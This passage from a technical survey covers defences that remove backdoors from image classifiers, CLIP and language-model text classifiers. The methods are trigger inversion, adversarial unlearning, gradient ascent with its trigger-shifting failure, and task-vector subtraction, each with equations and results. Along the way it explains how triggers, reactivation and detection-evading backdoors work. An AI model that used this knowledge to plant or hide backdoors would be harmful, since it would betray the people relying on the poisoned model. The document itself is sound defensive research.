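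The same procedure with the same small relearning set left an attack success rate of about 22% against Adaptive-Blend. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as suppressing a backdoor without removing every trace of it, so slight further training could bring the backdoor back, which is called reactivation. To remove a trigger feature that clean data preserve, a defender needs information that clean data don't contain, and the most direct source would be the trigger itself.

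## Finding the trigger and keeping the rest

A defender who has examples of the trigger can specify what the network should forget and leave everything else alone. They can take a clean picture of a dog, paste the trigger onto a copy and label both pictures "dog". The pictures differ only in the trigger, so if the network classifies the clean one as "dog" and the other as "cat", the trigger is responsible. Training on the pair reduces that difference and puts little pressure on the network to change how it responds to fur, muzzles and other features the pictures share.

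In the earlier cat classifier, clean data produced no error that would lower the weight of c. A triggered example, such as a dog with c and the label "dog", immediately produces one, which training can correct by lowering that weight. The defender doesn't need a picture of every unusual cat, because a feature that the trigger doesn't affect causes no errors on the triggered pictures. They can also measure whether the attack success rate is low enough, so they don't have to guess from clean accuracy when to stop.

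Most defenders have to find the trigger first, though, and a mistake at that stage becomes a mistake about what to forget.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstructed triggers from a trained network and a set of clean images. They reasoned that since a trigger sends almost any image to the target class, a small change is enough to move all images there. Moving them all to another class should take a larger change, because it has to outweigh what the images actually show. The defender therefore searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given class, repeats the search for each class, and checks whether one pattern is unusually small.

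The search describes a pattern by its colours Δ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta$$

so a pixel takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1 and stays as it was where the mask is 0. For each candidate class $y_t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x'),\,y_t)\big] + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

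The first term falls as the network assigns more images to the candidate class. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large patterns. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still redirected more than 99% of the clean images. They then scored each class by dividing the distance between its mask size and the median by the typical distance. They treated a class as infected if its mask was small and its score exceeded 2. Six backdoored networks scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

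To unlearn the backdoor, the defender pastes the reconstructed pattern onto clean images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the network. How well this works depends on how closely the pattern resembles the real trigger. For a traffic-sign network with a trigger of 16 pixels, the values in the reconstructed mask added up to 14.7, and the pattern appeared in the right corner. For a face network with a trigger of 576 pixels, the values added up to only 171.

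The reconstructed patterns matched the real triggers less closely in two face networks backdoored by an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. The patterns appeared in a different part of the image and were six and eleven times smaller than the real triggers, yet they worked nearly every time. They also excited the neurons associated with the backdoor less strongly. In one of these networks, the average activation of those neurons was 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed pattern and 17.1 with the real trigger. A pattern can therefore set off the backdoor without fully reproducing the trigger's effect on the network, so fine-tuning on it may leave some of the backdoor in place.

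The search also depends on the trigger being small and fixed. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, pointed out that such methods look for static pixel patterns, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. And the defender has to run a separate search for each class. For a face network with 1,283 classes, the full procedure took 5.2 hours, although an early ranking of the classes cut this to 1.3 hours.

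#### Unlearning a range of patterns

Many different patterns can set off the same backdoor, so a defender may do better to recover several. In *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022), Liu, Fan and colleagues did this with a method called BAERASER. They trained generators, small networks that turn random noise into candidate patterns. Each generator covered patterns above a different strength. They kept only the patterns that redirected enough of the test images.

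BAERASER then increases the network's error on the attacker's label, while training on clean data and penalising changes to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\big[\ell(f(x_c),y_c) - \ell(f(x_b),y_t)\big] + \beta\sum_k \omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta_{0,k}|$$

Here $x_c$ is a clean image with its correct label $y_c$, $x_b$ is an image with a recovered pattern, and $\theta_0$ contains the original weights. The factor $\omega_k$ is the size of the clean loss's gradient with respect to weight $k$, so it is large for weights that strongly affect clean performance. Changes to those weights are penalized more than changes to the others. The defender has already found the trigger, but still uses clean data to choose which weights to protect.

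In tests with three attacks, BAERASER reduced the average attack success rate on handwritten digits from 99.7% to 0.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 8.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7%.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. For the neuron-exciting attack on CIFAR-10, setting β to a thousandth of α reduced the attack success rate to 4.4%, but clean accuracy fell from about 84% to 62.8%. When β was 100 times α, the network kept 75.6% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 30.4% of the time. No setting in between removed the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues attributed the losses to catastrophic forgetting, which gets worse as unlearning continues. The losses may also have occurred because the recovered patterns contained some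 features that the network needed for its task.

### Ordinary features that work like triggers

Trigger inversion searches for any small change that produces the target class, so it can find a real feature of that class instead of the trigger. In the cat classifier, setting b to 1 makes the network label a dog "cat", just as setting c to 1 does. If b stands for cat ears and a few strokes are enough to suggest them, the search may well return those strokes. A defender who then trains the network to label dogs with those strokes "dog" will lower the weight of b, which the network needs to recognize every cat, and leave the weight of c unchanged.

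Zhao, Li and Chen (2024), in *UMA*, argued that natural backdoors in clean networks make many newer backdoors hard to detect. They attributed these natural backdoors largely to features learned from the target class's own training images. A trigger that covers the whole image, or shares features with the target class, may be no smaller than one of these natural patterns, in which case the defender can't use size to tell which pattern came from an attacker.

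There are two replies, and both use clean data to take the target class's ordinary features out of the search.

#### Isolating the clean features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, proposed a method called BTI-DBF. They treated the network as an early part $S_a$, which computes features, followed by a later part $S_b$, which uses them to choose a class. A mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 per feature separates the features that clean images need from the rest:

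$$\min_m\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),y\big) - \ell\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)\Big]$$

The first loss is small when the features inside the mask are enough for a correct answer. The minus sign makes the optimiser increase the second loss, so the features outside the mask should give wrong answers. In the cat classifier, the mask would cover a and b but not c.

The defender then trains a generator $G$ that alters images slightly, solving

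$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot m\big\| - \big\|(S_a(x)-S_a(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big]$$

with a limit on how far $G(x)$ may differ from $x$. The altered image should keep the clean features as they were and change the others as much as possible. This objective doesn't mention a target class, so the defender needs one search instead of one per class. On CIFAR-10 it took about a minute.

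Xu and colleagues tested whether the method had found the right backdoor by checking how the network classified the generated images. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which the network assigned them to the attacker's target class. Guessing would identify the target class about 10% of the time.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF without isolating clean features | Full BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
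| BadNets | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 24% | 100% |
| Input-aware attack (a different trigger for each image) | 18% | 22% | 100% |
| BppAttack (slightly coarser colours) | 16% | 44% | 98% |

Neural Cleanse did well on the two attacks that add a fixed pattern, but little better than chance on the other three. The middle column is a more informative comparison because it shows results for the same generator without the mask. The last column improves on it because the mask identifies which features to leave unchanged.

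To unlearn the backdoor, the defender trains the network to classify both the original and the altered images correctly and to compute similar features for each pair. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rates of the five attacks in the table to between 0.9% and 7.9%, and clean accuracy fell by one to four points. After only one round of inversion, BadNets still worked 21.5% of the time and BppAttack 42.3%, even though the generator was aimed at the right features. Xu and colleagues therefore had to alternate between finding patterns in the partly repaired network and unlearning them.

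BTI-DBF has the same weakness as the methods that keep what clean data use. If the trigger works through b, the mask protects b, and the generator must avoid the one feature it needs to change. Xu and colleagues tried to exploit this by training a backdoored network whose backdoor features could also classify clean images correctly. The defence still reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. This is encouraging, but an attacker with more time and no stake in the defence might exploit the weakness better.

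#### Removing the target class's features first

Unlearning-based Model Ablation (UMA) damages a copy of the network before searching it for triggers. For each class $k$, the defender trains the copy to stop recognising clean pictures of that class, in the hope that a backdoor leading to the class will survive. Any pattern that still produces class $k$ is then more likely to be a trigger. In the cat classifier, the copy would lose a and b, so only c could turn a dog into a cat.

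The difficulty is to remove the ordinary features without removing the backdoor too. Zhao and colleagues trained the copy $M'$ from the original network $M$ with the objective

$$\min_{M'} \sum_{x\in k}\big|M'(x)_k-l_k\big| + \sum_{x\notin k}\ell\big(M'(x),y\big) + \beta\sum_{x\notin k}\big\|M'(x)-M(x)\big\|$$

where $M'(x)_k$ is the copy's score for class $k$. The first term lowers this score on pictures of the class to $l_k$, the average score that pictures from other classes receive. Stopping at that level matters, because pushing the score lower could destroy the backdoor as well. The other two terms keep the copy's answers correct, and its scores close to the original ones, on pictures from other classes. The defender also freezes the first 40% to 50% of the layers, which detect edges and textures that triggers and ordinary objects probably share.

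Zhao and colleagues first tested UMA on 1,000 networks from a 2022 competition, half of which had backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. UMA averaged 91% and Neural Cleanse averaged 71.8%.

A second experiment is better evidence that the target class's own features were the obstacle. On CIFAR-10 networks with five other kinds of attack, the average was 89.6% when the defender damaged the copy before searching it and 65.6% when they searched the intact network. For an attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features, the figures were 89.0% and 50.3%, so searching the intact network was no better than guessing.

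UMA is a detector, so the defender still has to unlearn the backdoor in the original network. Its final filter shows how hard it is to separate triggers from natural patterns. The filter discards any pattern that also fools a separate clean network, because natural patterns tend to transfer between networks and triggers don't. For the attack that combines ordinary features, the filter reduced false alarms from 26% to 6% but raised the share of backdoored networks that UMA missed from 4% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reconstructed triggers also transferred because they contained some ordinary features.

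### Searching and unlearning together

The repeated rounds in BTI-DBF suggest that a defender should treat the search and the repair as one problem, since each repair changes which patterns work. I-BAU, an adversarial unlearning method from 2022, does this with the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation looks for one change δ, no larger than $C$, that causes as much error as possible when added to all $n$ clean images. The change must be shared because a trigger also works on many images. The outer minimisation then trains the network to resist that change. The defender only needs to set the size limit $C$, without knowing the target class or guessing the trigger's shape.

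The two steps affect each other, because the most harmful change depends on the weights. I-BAU takes account of this when it updates them. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss and $\delta(\theta)$ is the change that the search finds for weights θ, the gradient for the update is

$$\nabla_\theta H + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta(\theta)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The first part treats the change as fixed. The second accounts for how the change would shift if the weights moved. The second part would be zero if the search had found an exact maximum with no limit on the size of the change. In practice the search is approximate, so leaving out the second part can give a misleading update.

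Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that I-BAU's results varied widely between datasets. Against the five attacks in the earlier table, it left attack success rates of 0.6% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.1% on German traffic signs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, four of the five attacks still worked at least 95% of the time. Clean accuracy for the network with the Blended backdoor also fell from 72.4% to 53.5%. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so the number of classes alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Larger images may allow many harmful changes unrelated to the trigger, and unlearning those lowers accuracy without removing the backdoor. BTI-DBF kept all five attack success rates below 9% on the same photographs.

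Shared Adversarial Unlearning, a method from 2023, tries to avoid unlearning irrelevant changes. It compares the network under repair with the original backdoored one and concentrates on changed images that give the same wrong answer in both:

$$f(\tilde{x};\theta_0) = f(\tilde{x};\theta) \ne y$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the changed image, $\theta_0$ the original weights and θ the present ones. The original network sends triggered images to the target class almost every time. If a triggered image still goes there after some repair, both networks must give the same wrong answer. The restriction therefore excludes almost no trigger that is still working, provided that the search can reach it. It does exclude errors that the repair itself has introduced, which cannot be part of the original backdoor.

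The restriction doesn't exclude natural patterns, since those can fool both networks in the same way. In their 2026 work on adversarial unlearning, Zhu and colleagues therefore set the stricter condition that a never-poisoned network should classify the changed image correctly and the backdoored one should give the target class. Shared Adversarial Unlearning also accepts a repair if the repaired and backdoored networks disagree on a changed image, so the repaired network could pass by giving a different wrong answer.

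### Raising the error on suspected poison

A defender who trained the network may still have the poisoned dataset, and can then search it for the poisoned examples without reconstructing the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) relies on the fact that networks learn backdoors quickly. A trigger predicts its label perfectly and is easy for the network to detect, so early in training the loss on poisoned examples falls faster than the loss on most clean ones.

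The method makes this difference larger by training at first on the modified loss

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

where γ is a threshold. When an example's loss ℓ is above the threshold, training reduces it as usual. When it drops below, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. Clean examples therefore tend to stay near the threshold, while the network learns poisoned ones so quickly that their loss falls well below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of training examples with the lowest loss. For CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, so if an attacker has poisoned 10% of the data, the defender finds at most a tenth of the poison.

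The second stage is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction. The defender applies it to the isolated examples with their poisoned labels and trains on the rest as usual:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\ell(f(x_b),y_t)\big]$$

where $D_b$ is the isolated set and $D_c$ the remaining data. A small isolated set can be enough, because all the poisoned examples share the trigger and the target class. But some clean examples are also easy to learn. If they end up in the isolated set, the defender will be unlearning task features along with the trigger.

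Even with a perfect isolated set, the objective is flawed because the clean loss cannot fall below zero, while the poisoned loss can grow without limit. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the target class, it is 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. By then the backdoor has long stopped working, but the optimiser can still lower the objective by reducing the probability further, and may do so even if this slightly increases the clean loss.

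In experiments on CLIP, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2025) found that gradient ascent on real triggered examples could remove backdoors well, including some designed to resist removal, but that continuing for too long harmed the model. When they had to reconstruct the trigger, ascent often removed the backdoor but also substantially reduced clean accuracy. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) gave a more general reason for such failures. They argued that the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent, and that even simple correlations between them can cause trouble. A triggered picture of a dog has nearly everything in common with a clean one, so this dependence seems hard to avoid when unlearning a backdoor.

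### When the trigger moves to another class

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the attacker's answer without specifying which answer should replace it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that the trigger can end up attached to a different class, an effect they call trigger shifting.

The gradient of the loss shows how it happens. A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $y_t$ is the target class, then

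$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y_t}} = p_{y_t}-1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k\ne y_t)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the target class's score and raises each other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability.

Suppose a news classifier reads a world politics article containing a trigger for "sport", and gives probabilities of 90% for sport, 7% for business and 3% for world. If we apply one unlearning step of size 1 directly to the scores, sport falls by 0.10, business rises by 0.07 and world rises by 0.03, so business's lead over world, the correct answer, grows by 0.04. All the poisoned articles contain the trigger, so many such steps can teach the network to associate the trigger with business. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining classes as competing until one of them takes over the trigger.

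When a classifier has only two classes, lowering the probability of "positive" for a triggered film review raises the probability of "negative" by the same amount. Suppose the attacker's target was "positive" and, after unlearning, the network labels every triggered review negative. The attack success rate is then 0%, because no triggered negative review is labeled positive. But the network misclassifies every triggered positive review, so anyone who knows the trigger can use it to get a positive review labeled negative.

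The usual attack success rate therefore does not measure the damage. To detect it, Zhao and colleagues put the trigger into test texts from every class and measured how often the network still gave the correct label. They compared this triggered accuracy with that of a network retrained from scratch without the poisoned data.

#### Robust Gradient Ascent

Their remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. In outline, it minimises

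$$\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\ell(f(x_b),y_t)\big] + \beta\,d(\theta,\theta_{\text{base}})$$

where the weight $w$ shrinks during unlearning and $d$ measures how far the network has drifted from a clean base model. The early steps break the link between the trigger and the target class. As $w$ falls, there is less pressure to go on moving probability to some other class, and the clean data and the rest of the text can determine the answer. The last term keeps the network stable.

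Zhao and colleagues tested RGA on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, all used as text classifiers. They used three kinds of trigger. The text version of BadNets inserts a rare string such as "mn", AddSent inserts a fixed phrase, and HiddenKiller rewrites the text into an unusual sentence structure. They reported that RGA largely removed the backdoors while keeping clean accuracy high.

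*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) gives detailed figures for the same attacks on three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and social media posts, some containing hate speech (HSOL). The table shows RGA's results on DistilBERT. The label flip rate is the share of triggered texts from outside the target class that the network assigns to it.

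| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Label flip rate | Triggered accuracy | Triggered accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNets | 88.7% | 9.6% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| SST-2 | AddSent | 88.0% | 12.7% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| SST-2 | HiddenKiller | 89.3% | 25.1% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| AG News | BadNets | 88.7% | 11.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| AG News | AddSent | 88.2% | 11.2% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
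| AG News | HiddenKiller | 87.2% | 19.3% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| HSOL | BadNets | 94.7% | 7.2% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| HSOL | AddSent | 94.6% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| HSOL | HiddenKiller | 94.0% | 43.3% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Triggered accuracy is close to the retrained network's in every row, which is good evidence against trigger shifting. The label flip rates overstate how much of the backdoor remains, because a film-review classifier with 89% accuracy gets some negative reviews wrong even without a backdoor. A flip rate near 10% may therefore include little or no backdoor effect. HiddenKiller's rewriting also makes texts harder to classify. Even the retrained networks got only 74% to 79% of the rewritten texts right, so many of the flips in those rows probably come from the odd wording.

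The comparison covers 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and includes two newer models, Mistral and Qwen2. RGA was the strongest of the earlier methods in 38 of them, and in 37 of those 38 its triggered accuracy was within about five points of the retrained network's. The exception was HiddenKiller on news topics with Mistral, where RGA's triggered accuracy was 45.9% and the retrained network's was 78.5%.

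#### Asking for the same answer with and without the trigger

Chapagain and colleagues object that RGA still works by raising the loss on the attacker's answer, and so never specifies the right one. Their own method, TICU, goes back to pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger. If $p$ and $q$ are the network's class probabilities for a text without and with the trigger, TICU minimises

$$\ell_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h,h^t)\big] + \lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

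The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The cosine term similarly measures how much $h$ and $h^t$, the network's internal representations of the two texts, differ. A trigger that moved the text from one wrong class to another would still make $p$ and $q$ differ, so TICU directly penalises shifting. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values.

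TICU came closer than the best earlier method to the retrained network's triggered accuracy in 30 of the 45 combinations. For the AddSent attack on film reviews with Qwen2, for example, TICU's gap was 0.3 points and RGA's was 2.6. On hate speech with the same model, RGA did better against both AddSent and HiddenKiller.

Removing the penalty on weight changes did more harm than removing any other part. In one case, the label flip rate rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. In these tests, the penalty helped the network forget the backdoor as well as preserve the task, even though it holds the weights near their backdoored values. The reason is unclear from the experiment.

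The defender still needs the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used a clustering method to find suspicious training texts, then took the words, phrases or sentence structure that those texts had in common as the trigger. They didn't measure how often this step chose the wrong texts, so the results apply to the whole procedure and don't show how much better it would do with the exact trigger.

Knowing the exact trigger may not be enough either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports experiments on image classifiers that had unlearned a known trigger. The original trigger's success rate fell to near chance, but other patterns found by searching the network remained highly effective, particularly when the search allowed larger changes. Some of those patterns may use natural features that would also fool a clean network. Others may activate the attacker's rule in a different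 way, in which case the defender has taught the network to ignore one pattern but has not removed the backdoor.

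## Separating the clean task and the backdoor as directions in the network

A defender could try to undo what the network learned from the poisoned data, whatever patterns now trigger the backdoor, instead of teaching it to ignore one pattern. We can treat the network's weights as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and training moves that point. If learning the task moved the point in one direction and learning the backdoor moved it in another, the defender can move it back along the backdoor's direction and keep what the network learned about the task. They don't have to decide which neurons to keep, because a direction can involve many neurons at once.

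The attacker needs to keep clean accuracy high, so the weight changes that installed the backdoor must have had little effect on clean answers. Reversing those changes should also have little effect on clean answers. If so, the defender only has to find the right direction and doesn't need clean examples of every feature worth keeping.

### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the basic tool. It starts with a pre-trained network, one that has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tunes it on a task. The task vector is the resulting change in the weights:

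$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Adding the vector to the pre-trained weights gives the network the skill, and subtracting it makes the network worse at that skill. For example, users can subtract vectors to make a language model produce less toxic text or to remove an image model's ability to read printed words.

Networks aren't linear, so two changes to the weights could easily interfere with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out the condition under which they don't, which they call weight disentanglement. If two tasks have separate sets of inputs $D_1$ and $D_2$, the condition is

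$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1) & \text{if } x\in D_1\\ f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_2\tau_2) & \text{if } x\in D_2\end{cases}$$

and on all other inputs the network behaves as it did before fine-tuning. In other words, each vector changes the answers only on its own task's inputs. To measure how far a network falls short of this, they counted how often the network with both vectors disagreed with the network that had only the relevant one.

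In CLIP, disagreements were rare near the pre-trained weights and more common when both α's exceeded 1. Subtracting a task's vector from ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, lowered accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0%, averaged over eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was meant to be preserved, fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.

Pre-training seems to make tasks separable in this way. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights instead, networks of the same design averaged 48.5% on the individual tasks, but a network with all eight vectors added scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one. So a defender can't assume that tasks are separable in a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, as many networks in backdoor research are.

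In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, then subtracted the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's. Adding increasing multiples of this difference to the clean copy sharply raised the attack success rate and left accuracy almost unchanged. This is direct evidence that a backdoor can have a direction of its own. Most defenders couldn't repeat the calculation because it requires a clean copy fine-tuned for the same task.

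### TBAR: strengthening the backdoor to find it

Abdelraheem and colleagues estimate the direction from the backdoored network alone. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), has three steps.

1. Collect a small set of triggered inputs and label them with the attacker's target class.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored network on this set alone, so that its weights go from $\theta_b$ to $\theta_{b+t}$.
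3. Subtract a multiple of the change from the original backdoored weights:

$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau_t$$

The second step strengthens the backdoor to find the direction in which the weights move when the network learns it. The defender then moves the weights in the opposite direction, testing different values of α on a validation set to decide how far. Because TBAR fixes the direction in advance, the defender only has to choose α. Gradient ascent can change direction at every step, and it damaged CLIP when it ran for too long.

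The cat classifier shows what subtraction can and can't do. Its score is 2a + 4b + 4c − 3, and the first trigger sets c to 1. Ordinary training changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and it treats the constant as the weight of a feature that is always 1. Fine-tuning on triggered dogs labelled "cat" therefore raises the weight of c and the constant by equal amounts. If we scale that amount to 1, subtracting α times the change gives

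$$2a+4b+(4-\alpha)c-(3+\alpha)$$

A triggered dog now scores 1 − 2α and a cat with only b scores 1 − α. Any α between 0.5 and 1 removes the backdoor and still classifies every cat correctly. An α above 1 misclassifies the cats with only b, because the estimated direction includes a change to the constant, which clean images also depend on.

If the trigger sets b instead, no value of α works, because the triggered dog and the cat with only b look identical to this classifier. The definition of weight disentanglement excludes this case because it requires the two tasks to have different inputs. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind CLIP and most language models. When each task depends on one distinguishing pattern, subtraction successfully unlearns a task if the tasks to be kept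 are irrelevant to it or contradict it. A trigger that uses c is irrelevant to recognising cats, but one that uses b relies on the same pattern as the clean task.

#### Tests with a known trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the image part of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three datasets: SUN397 (photographs of scenes), CIFAR-100 and a sample of ImageNet. They poisoned 3% of each training set and gave the defender 2,000 triggered examples. The table shows averages over four runs. CLIP could already classify about 60% of the images in each dataset before fine-tuning, so the last column compares the accuracy TBAR lost with the accuracy fine-tuning added.

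| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Share of fine-tuning gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNets | 91.40% → 1.25% | 74.43% → 70.68% | 29% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 99.92% → 0.00% | 74.72% → 73.36% | 10% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 99.62% → 0.00% | 74.71% → 73.31% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 99.96% → 0.02% | 88.77% → 85.61% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 99.98% → 0.18% | 88.71% → 85.17% | 13% |
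| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 99.72% → 0.04% | 88.66% → 87.61% | 4% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 93.56% → 1.96% | 67.23% → 63.85% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 99.91% → 0.00% | 67.50% → 66.06% | 18% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 99.86% → 0.00% | 67.64% → 65.77% | 23% |

Subtraction removed almost all of the backdoor in every case. Abdelraheem and colleagues emphasise that the purified models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy, but the last column shows a larger loss as a share of what fine-tuning had gained. An owner who fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then removed a BadNets backdoor would lose nearly half of that gain.

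The results were fairly insensitive to the choice of α. For WaNet, making it 10% smaller or larger than the best value hardly changed either measure. Adding more triggered examples did not clearly help, and mixing clean examples into the set made the results worse, as expected if the aim is to isolate the trigger's direction.

They also tested whether weight disentanglement explained the results. They split the total change since pre-training into the scaled trigger vector and the remainder, which they treated as the clean task's vector. The disagreement described above was low over a large range of α values. The result on clean images adds little, because it mostly repeats the finding that the purified model still classifies them correctly. The result on triggered images is more informative, because low disagreement at full strength requires the trigger vector to install the backdoor in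 the pre-trained model by itself.

Other pre-trained networks gave similar results but lost more clean accuracy. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional version of CLIP, removing BadNets on SUN397 left an attack success rate of 5.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5%. With DINO, a transformer that learns from images without captions, the method removed the backdoors but lost about five points on CIFAR-100. TBAR also removed BadMerging, an attack that optimises its trigger to survive when someone combines the weights of several models. The attack's success rate fell to 0.14% or less, depending on how the models had been combined, and accuracy fell by about half a point.

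#### Keeping knowledge outside the sample

A larger experiment bears more directly on the choice of what to keep. Abdelraheem and colleagues backdoored all of CLIP using 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. They compared TBAR, which used 1,500 triggered examples, with three defences that fine-tune on 100,000 clean ones. They then tested the purified models on SUN397 and CIFAR-100, neither of which was used in the fine-tuning.

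For the Blended attack, the backdoored model scored 64.7% on CIFAR-100 before TBAR and 64.9% after. The three clean-data defences reduced its score to 52.3%, 52.0% and 37.9%. On SUN397, TBAR lost less than a point and the others lost about seven points. The clean-data defences had therefore overwritten knowledge that their 100,000 examples didn't cover. These results are good evidence for keeping whatever the backdoor doesn't use, at least when the defender knows the trigger.

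The same experiment included BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch against CLIP using real pictures of the target class. In the larger ViT-L/14 model, BadCLIP still worked at least 73% of the time after each clean-data defence, while TBAR reduced the attack's success rate from 99.97% to 0.14%. In the smaller model, using TBAR against BadCLIP lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 or less for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. A trigger built from the target class's own features may be harder to subtract without reducing clean accuracy, though this is only one case.

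All the attacks in these tests gave triggered images the wrong label or caption, even SIG, which Barni and colleagues designed as a clean-label attack. The results therefore don't show whether a vector can isolate a trigger that the network learned from correctly labelled images.

#### Using one vector on another network

A trigger vector that describes only how a network responds to the trigger should also work on other networks with the same trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and SUN397, all of which had the same trigger as the ImageNet model. The CIFAR-100 models also had the same target class, "orange", but the target for the SUN397 models was "river".

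The attack success rate fell below 1% for all three attacks on CIFAR-100, and to between 1.0% and 5.1% on SUN397. The drop on SUN397 suggests that much of the vector concerns how the network detects the trigger, since the link to "orange" would be useless there.

The worst case was Blended on SUN397, where clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%. CLIP scored 61.5% on that dataset before any fine-tuning, so the vector taken from another network removed nearly all of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning, along with the backdoor. WaNet's vector lowered accuracy by only about one point on the same dataset. Evidently, a vector from one network can remove another network's backdoor and still remove much of what that network learned about the clean task.

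Pawlak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added one backdoor vector to another. This strengthened the second vector's attack considerably when the triggers differed only in position or random pattern, and less when the target class or task differed.

### Subtraction when the trigger is unknown

TBAR mainly requires a set of triggered examples. To work without them, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a trigger with DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes CLIP represent different images in nearly the same way. They treated the class that the network assigned to images with this pattern as the target, and used those images to compute the vector.

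The real trigger kept getting weaker even after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so they kept raising α for about ten more steps, stopping sooner if clean accuracy fell too far. For the smaller model, the limit was 90% of the original clean accuracy.

| Model | Attack | Before | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
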